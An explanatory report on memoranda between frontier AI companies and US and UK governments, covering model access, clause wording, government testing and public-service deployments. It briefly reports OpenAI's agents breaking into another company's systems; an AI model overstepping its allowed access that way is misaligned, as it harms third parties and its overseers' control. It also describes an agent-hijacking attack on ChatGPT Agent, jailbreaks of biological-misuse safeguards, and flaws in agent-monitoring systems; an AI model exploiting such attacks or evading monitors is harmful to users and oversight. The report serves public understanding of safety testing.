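# What Agreements Between Frontier AI Companies and Smaller States Commit Each Side To

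## How a memorandum between a company and a state works

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have signed a series of agreements with national governments. Many are memoranda of understanding, which are signed documents that record what two parties intend to do together, usually without legal force. A memorandum between a company and a state typically covers some mix of four matters: access to the company's models for testing; exchange of information about the models' capabilities and risks; computing capacity, or "compute" (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs); and deployment, which here mostly means using the models in government offices, schools and public services.

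These memoranda are cautiously worded, though ministers tend to announce them as partnerships. What each side commits to depends a good deal on whether a sentence uses "may" or "will".

### The companies, the institutes and the smaller states

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes open models, which anyone can download and inspect, from closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or a programming interface. Frontier companies mostly sell closed models, so an outsider who wants to see more than a customer does needs the company's permission, which is why access is negotiated.

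A company's usual government counterpart for testing is an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Other institutes are much younger, and a state gains little from promised access to models if it has no staff to use it. Australia's institute was "currently being established" in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

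"Smaller state" here means any state other than the United States and China. "Smaller" refers to a country's position in AI, not its population or wealth, so Japan counts, as does the United Kingdom, the strongest of the group. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a closely related category, places that host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. They follow Californian law in counting a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they estimate that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below that threshold. These places are alike, they write, in that "each must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". The claim about tax is slightly overstated, since some of these companies have local offices, but the main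 point holds. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company.

### Why governments choose a memorandum

Official guides describe memorandums of understanding in similar terms. USAID's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020), which the US foreign-aid agency wrote for staff who work with companies, defines one as a "signed non-obligating and legally non-binding document" about intentions, roles and responsibilities. DFAT's *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry on documents between governments, describes them as essentially political commitments that create no legal rights or obligations. Not-for-profit Law's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2025), a fact sheet for Australian community groups, calls a memorandum "an agreement to agree".

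A memorandum is attractive because a minister can sign it within weeks. A contract takes longer because the parties have to settle price, deliverables and liability before work starts, and public bodies usually have to invite competing bids. A law binds every company in the market, but parliament has to pass it, and a foreign developer might avoid a small market rather than comply. The US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a submission to United Nations lawyers, describes the main benefit as flexibility with minimal procedure; for example, Congress does not have to approve anything. USAID adds the more practical reason that negotiating the text forces both sides to spell out what they expect of each other.

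Governments that sign agreements with AI companies also want publicity. The Australian Government says its arrangements with technology firms are a way to "set expectations", signal intent and attract investment.

The US government lists forms of cooperation that need a binding text rather than a memorandum, including any that must allocate intellectual property or oblige someone to pay costs. Its list concerns dealings between states, but the same reasoning applies to companies. If a ministry wants to buy 50,000 chatbot licences, or a company wants to rent a data centre, the two sides to the deal have to sign a contract, whatever the memorandum contains.

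### What "not legally binding" means in practice

If a company ignores a non-binding clause, the government cannot go to court to enforce it or claim damages. DFAT's model text expressly rules out taking disputes to a tribunal or third party, leaving the participants to settle them by consultation. USAID requires a disclaimer that the document obliges nobody to spend money and gives third parties no rights, so a citizen or a rival firm could not sue on it either. The AI memoranda contain similar wording. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic is "not intended to have legal effect", and the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "voluntary, not legally binding".

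Such a line is worth looking for in every memorandum, because the title doesn't settle whether the document is binding. The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the United States has signed memoranda it considers binding. A memorandum can also be binding in part, usually in its clauses on confidentiality and intellectual property, and Not-for-profit Law treats this as a standard question for anyone drafting one. No international rulebook covers documents between a company and a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on non-binding agreements, but its drafting committee deliberately left out private entities, as its chair explained in a June 2026 statement, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). The legal effect of these documents therefore depends on ordinary domestic law and on what the two sides evidently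 intended.

The remaining penalty for breaking a memorandum is political. The US government acknowledges that a non-binding text "may carry significant moral or political weight", and states respond politically when another state breaks a political promise. A company that broke its word could face public criticism from a minister, less welcoming regulators, or other governments that hesitate to sign. It is hard to judge how much this deters anyone. These consequences follow only if people can see that the company broke its word, which requires a clause specific enough for a breach to be clear. The minister who announced the partnership also has reasons to keep quiet if it disappoints.

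A memorandum can also lead to binding deals. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic allows for separate arrangements but rules out preferential treatment in procurement. The US Geological Survey's internal rules go further and forbid staff to use a memorandum to justify a contract. Such rules keep the formal competition open, but they do less about the informal head start of a company whose engineers have already spent months with a ministry learning what it needs.

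### The ladder of access

"Access to models" can mean very different things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time a tester gets. The ladder below combines the first two into a single scale from least to most access, which is cruder but easier to compare with a clause.

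| Kind of access | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Meetings or documents, often under the name "technical exchange" | What company staff believe about the model and choose to share | Whether they are right |
| Public product | The same service as any customer, after release | How the model behaves in ordinary use | Dangers before release; abilities behind the safeguards |
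| Early access | The finished model, before the public has it | Obvious dangers and weak safeguards, while the company can still act | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that does not refuse, or one with its filters off | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | Behaviour that no question happened to trigger |
| Internals and training information | The model's inner workings, the ability to retrain it, facts about its training data and the company's own tests | Hidden abilities that questioning misses; whether the company's safety claims hold up | How the company uses the model in-house |

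The step to reduced safeguards matters because it helps testers learn what a model can do. If a model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. A tester who has only the finished product cannot reliably tell which, and a clever user may later find a way round the safeguards.

Access to a model's internals helps because testing by asking questions is inefficient when a tester can try only some of a practically unlimited number of prompts. With the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, the tester can estimate directly how likely a harmful answer is, instead of asking repeatedly and counting. Retraining the model on a small set of examples can also bring out an ability that ordinary prompts don't. Companies have reason to be reluctant to share the probabilities, since they can also reveal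 a model's size and design.

A company can also share more or less information about training and internal tests. The most limited form is an attestation. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI assured METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The most extensive form includes full test reports and a breakdown of the training data.

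The time testers have affects all of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can run their existing tools and catch obvious problems but usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones.

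In 2026 some evaluators received more access than the top level of the ladder provides. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for work that evaluators do inside a company with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. One METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. No government institute was an evaluator in either case.

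Outside the EU's rules, a tester mostly gets the access the company decides to give. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, describes outside access as often limited to putting questions to the model. It says this access "remains dependent on developer discretion", though the paper counts the American and British institutes among the examples of deeper access. A memorandum is one way for a state to limit that discretion in advance.

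### Five questions to put to a clause

Whether a memorandum commits either side to anything depends on its wording. Five questions cover most of what matters: who acts, how strong the verb is, what exactly they promise, by when, and what happens if they don't do it.

Government lawyers choose the verbs in a memorandum deliberately. DFAT's drafting table replaces the "shall" of a treaty with "will". The US government prefers "should", "intend to" or "expect to", and advises against "will" because it can leave readers unsure whether the text is binding. In a document that disclaims legal force, "will" creates no legal duty, but it is the strongest verb available, and anyone can check later whether the promised action happened. "Intends to" describes a party's plans on the day of signing, which can change. "May explore" adds no commitment, because the parties were already free to explore.

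A clause can be firmly worded and still commit a company to very little, as with "will explore." The useful distinction is between clauses that name a specific act a party will carry out and clauses under which the parties may look into one.

Here are two clauses, both invented for illustration.

> **Invented clause A:** The Company and the Institute may explore opportunities for the Institute to access the Company's models.

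> **Invented clause B:** The Company will give the Institute access to each new frontier model at least 14 days before public release.

Clause A assigns the action to both parties, so neither is responsible for it. The verb is the weakest available, and its object is only "opportunities". The access could be as little as a briefing, and the clause sets no date for it. The parties would comply if they held one inconclusive meeting or did nothing at all.

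Clause B is far better because it names the party that will act, uses the verb "will", and ties the deadline to an event everyone can observe. If the company releases the model before giving the institute access, it has broken its commitment, and the institute can say so unless a confidentiality term prevents it.

Yet clause B leaves several points unsettled. "Access" could mean access to the finished product with every safeguard on. The company could argue that a release is only an update, not a "new frontier model". Fourteen days normally include ten working days, which is half the European norm but more than the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had. The company might keep changing the model during those two weeks, so the institute might not test the version that the public gets. The clause also doesn't cover results, so the company could release the model on day fourteen without breaching it, even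 if the institute found something alarming on day thirteen. A tougher draft would specify the kind of access and the version, let the institute publish its findings, and commit the company to replying in writing before release.

This method measures only the published text, which may not be the whole arrangement. The British memorandum with OpenAI is expressly without prejudice to binding agreements, and it refers to a partnership that OpenAI already had with the UK institute. A clause like A can coexist with much deeper access in practice, so it is good evidence of what the company was willing to promise in public but only weak evidence of what the tester gets.

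### Evaluation leverage and legitimacy

A state might want evaluation leverage, which here means the power to choose what to test, get the access that the test needs, and have the result change what the company does. Clause B covers only access. Under it, an institute could receive every model two weeks early but run only the tests that the company suggests, and the company could ignore its report.

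The power to act on findings is the rarest of these. Almost no evaluation body has it in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, and none of those jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A smaller state that wants a company to respond to a finding has to rely on persuasion, publicity, its influence as a customer, or whatever the company has agreed to.

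The company gains legitimacy, the public standing that comes from being seen to work with a government or have its trust. When Britain announced its memorandum with OpenAI, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* that this kind of change "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI". The statement that the memorandum has no legal force was in the notes to editors at the bottom. It isn't improper for a company to gain standing this way, and the company deserves it if an institute has tested its models hard and the company has fixed the problems found. But the company gains that standing on the day of the signing, while the state still has to wait for the first model to arrive.

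## The United States: agreements to test models before release

The American government should be better placed than any other to get good terms from frontier AI companies. Most of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the government can regulate them, buy from them and restrict their exports. The terms it has obtained are therefore a useful comparison for the agreements that smaller states have signed.

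### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". The two sides would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

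On paper, these agreements go well beyond a promise to explore opportunities, because they cover access to models before public release. But "framework" is NIST's summary, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the companies wrote that they "will" hand over each model or only that they intend to.

The institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that observers expected it to move from safety towards speeding AI up. But it kept testing models. The bigger change was an apparent shift in federal policy from safety questions, such as whether AI systems reflect human values, to security questions, such as cyberattacks, which the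 Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that the agency had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". Nobody explained which clauses had changed. The companies accepted the changes, for reasons that are unclear, and the episode shows how easily a new administration can reopen a memorandum.

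Companies could also stay out of the agreements. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed by late June 2026, when the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models.

### More than 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released. This is the best evidence that the agreements produce real access. NIST gives the figure after describing tests before release, tests after release and other research, so it isn't a count of models that government scientists checked before launch. It also can't be compared with the UK institute's 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations. The agency did not disclose the models or the findings.

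According to the release, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across government can take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

### The flaws that testers found in 2025

For what the testing has achieved, the most detailed evidence comes from two accounts that the companies published on 12 September 2025.

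OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team learn how the system was built, and the team later found two new security vulnerabilities in the released version. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone plants text that the AI mistakes for legitimate instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

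That is an impressive result, and early access made the discovery easier, but the team made it after the product had launched.

From May 2025, the British testers tried to get round the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons and other biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly, and when OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, the testers could attack it again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the filters that detect harmful requests.

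Anthropic gave both institutes access to similar filters, including before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the government testers with finding several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but restructured the safeguard after one jailbreak exposed a deeper problem. The company attributes the results partly to the depth of access. Testers could start with an unprotected model, work up to a fully protected one, and see the filter's scores as they refined an attack.

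So government testing did change what the companies built. But a company would want these findings, because a flaw in a product is embarrassing and fixing it is usually less disruptive than delaying a launch. Neither company describes a case in which a government finding held up a release. The public also has only the companies' version of the details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which is CAISI's own statement, is three short paragraphs that refer readers to the two company posts, and the British AI Security Institute did the same.

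OpenAI's account also describes deeper access for the British team than for the American one, so the United States may not be the upper limit on what a government can obtain. The comparison is rough because the two teams had different tasks, but a skilled institute can evidently get deep access without American power behind it.

### What the press releases leave out

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of these agreements, original or renegotiated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original ones did not provide for public transparency about testing. The May 2026 announcement was also hard to find for a while, because the Commerce Department took down its page about the new agreements later that month without explaining why, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US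 government website*.

What outsiders know therefore comes mostly from the two NIST announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

| Matter | What NIST has announced | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access to "major new models" before and after release | How many days testers get; which models count as major |
| Depth | Developers "frequently" supply versions with fewer safeguards or none | Whether they have to; whether testers can examine a model's internals or training data |
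| Choice of tests | A focus on national security capabilities and risks | Whether a company can refuse a test |
| A bad result | Feedback to the company and "voluntary product improvements" | Whether the company must reply, fix the problem or delay the release |
| Publication | No stated rule | Whether CAISI can publish a finding that the company dislikes |

The row on bad results matters most for evaluation leverage. The word "voluntary" suggests that the company decides what to do with a finding, but a confidential clause could require more, such as a written reply. CAISI may be moving towards publishing less. The investment site Value The Markets reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The site is a weak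 source for such a significant claim, but the claim would fit with the secrecy around the government's newer testing scheme.

### The 30-day window and the White House accord

Trump created that scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order asks officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, may get the models before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.

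The order's 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still comply. A full 30 days would compare well with the European Union's norm of 20 business days. The number emerged from competing proposals. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

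Officials finished the framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They then decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that allies were left uncertain, and that nobody would confirm whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the document on 10 September. Without the text, a smaller state's negotiators can't ask for the American terms.

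Company leaders also made a looser promise to the president in person. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI generally, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these steps gives government testers a role. On 3 December, officials and the companies added some dates, according to a Reuters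 report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board review, saying they "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. It is easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether an auditor hired by the company is independent.

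### What Washington can do that smaller states cannot

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, the administration had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

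The dispute began after a company found, in testing, a way round Fable's safeguards. The company was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department's letter did not deal with Fable 5.

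The legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible on its face, but Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that Commerce had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Whatever the courts decide, the government used export law to get a frontier model off the market within hours of an alarming finding. A voluntary testing agreement would not have been enough, since Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request. A smaller state can ban a product at home and lose access to it, but it can't get a model withdrawn worldwide by sending a letter. Export law also lets Washington restrict sales of AI chips, which affects data centres abroad.

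The government is also a very large customer. MeriTalk, a trade publication, noted the Pentagon's recent deals with big technology firms in its coverage of the May agreements. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The Pentagon has also used its buying power as a punishment, by cutting off Anthropic, which challenged the decision in court. It is not known how much the prospect of gaining or losing sales affects what companies concede on testing, but a ministry in a smaller state that wants a few thousand licences has much less to offer or withhold.

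Classified knowledge is a different kind of advantage because it improves the tests. To judge whether a model would help a hostile state break into a power grid, testers need to know how such attacks work, and much of that is secret. Anthropic says governments have expertise it lacks in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Britain also has some of this expertise. A new institute in a country with small intelligence services will struggle to match that expertise, even with the same access to the model.

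Washington can also affect the agreements that other governments sign with companies under American jurisdiction. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, but had since dropped the request. If the report is right, the best-equipped testing body outside the United States needs Washington's consent as well as the companies' to get models before release.

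## The United Kingdom: three published texts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The exact wording of Britain's memoranda with frontier AI companies is public, unlike that of the American agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed three in 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from 13 February. The UK government published its memorandum with OpenAI on 21 July and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) on 11 December. All three are voluntary and have no legal force. The table gives their operative words on access, information, computing capacity and public services.

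| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | No clause | No clause | "providing" the AI Security Institute with "priority technical access" |
| Information and research | "will continue their research collaboration" | "will collaborate"; this "may include" a new information-sharing programme | "will deepen its work" through "enhanced technical information exchange" |
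| Compute | "intend to deepen" the partnership by "exploring" future infrastructure, among other things | "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" | No clause on chips or data centres |
| Public services | "are collaborating to explore" | "will collaborate to identify opportunities" | "will explore", "may offer", "will seek to develop" |

### Anthropic, February 2025

The firmest promise in the Anthropic memorandum is that DSIT and the company "will continue their research collaboration", through Anthropic's partnership with the AI Security Institute, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they bring. They will also work together to reduce those risks. The wording is as strong as a non-binding text allows, but the memorandum doesn't describe what the two sides were already doing, so readers can't judge the promise from the text alone. It also doesn't mention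 testing, or access to models before their release.

The government could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if the company had stopped working with the institute altogether, but no clause barred the company from handing over its models later than before or with more of their safeguards switched on.

On public services, the two sides "are collaborating to explore" how AI could improve how people find government information and services online. The government "will prioritize" responsiveness to public needs, privacy and trust in whatever it builds, which is one of the few commitments in the three texts that the state makes alone. These principles are sensible, but it would be hard to show that a ministry had failed to prioritise trust.

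The rest of the text lists what the parties "intend" to explore, which covers science, start-ups, the Anthropic Economic Index (the company's data on how people use its models), and the supply chain for advanced AI together with Britain's future infrastructure. Only the last item relates to compute, and it doesn't specify a site, a number of chips or an amount of money.

### OpenAI, July 2025

Each working section of the OpenAI memorandum begins with something broad that the parties "will" do, then lists specific things this "may include". For example, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's infrastructure goals. That "may include exploring" the company's participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has picked out for data centres, so the memorandum doesn't commit OpenAI even to explore taking part.

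The section on information has the same structure. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding" of capabilities and security risks. This collaboration "may include" an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute, with a new programme for sharing technical information. On paper this is weaker than Anthropic's clause, because OpenAI could have ended its work with the institute and still complied with the text, provided it discussed risks with some other part of government.

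OpenAI's announcement (2025) described the agreement's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". That is more accurate than most ministers' descriptions of such documents.

Yet the institute's testers had deep access to OpenAI's unreleased safeguards during the same months, and this access does not appear in the public text. The companies' actual cooperation therefore should not be ranked by how strongly their commitments are worded.

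OpenAI's business with the British government also began before the memorandum. According to the company, officials had used its technology to build a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, the government's website. OpenAI's technology also powered several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants, including one that sorts the public's responses to consultations.

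### Google DeepMind, December 2025

Google DeepMind's memorandum is the longest and most specific of the three, particularly about science. British researchers "will receive priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools, and the text names four: AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. A British laboratory that asked for AlphaGenome and had to wait behind everyone else would have grounds to complain.

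The clauses on public services are looser. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to departments, and "will explore" a version of its Gemini models for government with Google Cloud. It "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini grounded in England's national curriculum that meets the government's expectations for safety in education. The company would meet that last commitment even if it tried and failed, but the product is specific enough that a parent or journalist could ask in a year whether it exists.

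The company "will deepen its work" with the institute by exchanging information about capabilities and their effects in the world. The text's examples include economic effects, emerging security risks and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". These indicators could be valuable because a government that wants early warning of a jump in capabilities needs to know what is happening inside the companies, such as how much of their research AI already does, and it can't learn this by testing a finished product. The memorandum doesn't specify which indicators the company will share, or how often.

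The document also has a page of general terms, most of which the earlier memoranda lack. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028, and has no procedure for ending it early. It creates no financial commitments and does not oblige either party to reach a commercial agreement. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates in any competition for government work, and the parties say they do not intend to create a conflict of interest in a later procurement. Data protection law applies to whatever they share, and they need a separate agreement before either processes personal data for the other.

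The general terms also name the parties as DSIT, signing for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's British chief executive, signed the text, but Britain's counterpart is an American company subject to American law.

### What "priority technical access" leaves undefined

The December text is the only one of the three with a clause on access to models. That clause ends a sentence stating that the partnership "will advance" joint research, with Google DeepMind giving the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". Because "will advance" applies to the research and not to the access, the clause could be a promise of access for any testing the institute wants to do, or only a description of how the joint research will work.

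"Technical" suggests access to the models themselves rather than just a briefing. That could mean anything from an ordinary programming interface to a version with its safeguards removed, or access to the model's inner workings. "Priority" doesn't specify whom the institute comes ahead of. It might come ahead of paying customers, academic researchers or other governments, but it is unclear whether it would ever come ahead of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

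The clause also doesn't specify when access must begin. If Google released a new Gemini model on a Monday morning and gave the institute an account that afternoon, a week before any other outside researcher got one, that would be priority technical access to a frontier model. But the institute would have had no chance to find a flaw before the public could exploit it. The text also doesn't specify how long testers may keep their access, whether "frontier models" includes those that Google uses only internally, or what the company must do with a bad result.

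The two sides already worked together, so they may have used "priority" as shorthand for arrangements both understood and seen no need to spell it out. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates their work on testing Google DeepMind's most capable models to November 2023. However, a new minister or a new head of policy at Google would find little in the wording to hold the other side to.

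### The separate research memorandum

On the same day, Google DeepMind and the institute announced a second memorandum, on research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. Isaac and Larter, writing for Google DeepMind, also list access to the company's "proprietary models" and describe the agreement as broadening the partnership from testing to more basic research.

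Both accounts include work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If that reasoning reflects what drives the answer, a monitor can read it and catch a model planning something harmful. The two organisations had already worked on this with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, in a paper whose title calls the opportunity "fragile".

For a project on the economy, the teams plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity, which should help predict how AI will affect jobs. Isaac and Larter also describe a project on what they call socioaffective misalignment, which the institute's shorter post leaves out. It concerns the possibility that a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for the user's wellbeing.

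Unlike testing alone, this kind of agreement lets a state's scientists learn how a frontier company works and help develop methods that other testers can use. It also reduces the institute's independence, though probably only modestly. Joint authorship is normal in science, but it means the institute tests the models of a company with which it also writes papers, and the company has a say in what those papers contain.

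### How Claude came to GOV.UK

The most visible product of the three memoranda so far is an assistant for GOV.UK that runs on Anthropic's Claude. It is an agent, meaning it can act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions, and it will first serve people looking for work.

DSIT chose the supplier through an open competition. In August 2025 the UK government invited AI developers to join a trial of agents in public services. DSIT published the formal notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August and gave bidders until noon on 12 September. The notice listed the contract's value as £0, below the threshold for the fuller procurement rules, and based the award on a technical evaluation.

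A government can hold a competition for an unpaid contract because the winner expects benefits other than a fee. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the trade association techUK told its members that the offer was a 12-month pro bono pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment" and a chance to set the template for AI in public services worldwide. techUK acknowledged that working for free would limit who could take part, and it pointed smaller firms towards paid contracts that were likely to follow. Under one such contract on record, the UK government paid £99,000 for cloud engineering on the agents project between January and March 2026.

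The UK government announced Anthropic's role on 27 January 2026 in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Use of the assistant would be optional, and officials expected a pilot to begin later that year, already behind the tender's estimated start date of 1 October 2025. An early government notice to suppliers had planned a national rollout for 2026/27, but Government Transformation's *Agentic AI trial to support citizens with life admin* later gave late 2027 as the date for scaling up.

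It is unclear whether the memorandum helped Anthropic win the tender for the assistant. Anthropic calls the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the signing, though the memorandum leaves future procurement decisions open and Anthropic's rivals could also enter the competition. Before entering, Anthropic had spent six months discussing with the department how AI could help people use government services online, which is what the tender was for. The public record doesn't make clear who else bid or how the department scored the bids, so a head start can't be ruled out, although there is no good evidence of favouritism.

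The arrangement includes some protection against dependence on Anthropic. According to Government Transformation, the government has pledged to own the finished product. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, with the aim that civil servants can maintain the system on their own. The government could then run the software around the model, but Anthropic would still own the model itself. Switching to a competitor's model would mean testing the whole service again, and by then the government might have to pay for what it had been getting free.

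### The data centre that OpenAI paused

In September 2025, two months after signing its memorandum, OpenAI announced a British branch of Stargate, its data-centre programme, with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale as partners. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), the plan was for 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at sites in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000. The sites were in one of the government's AI Growth Zones, so the project seemed to put the "may include exploring" clause into practice.

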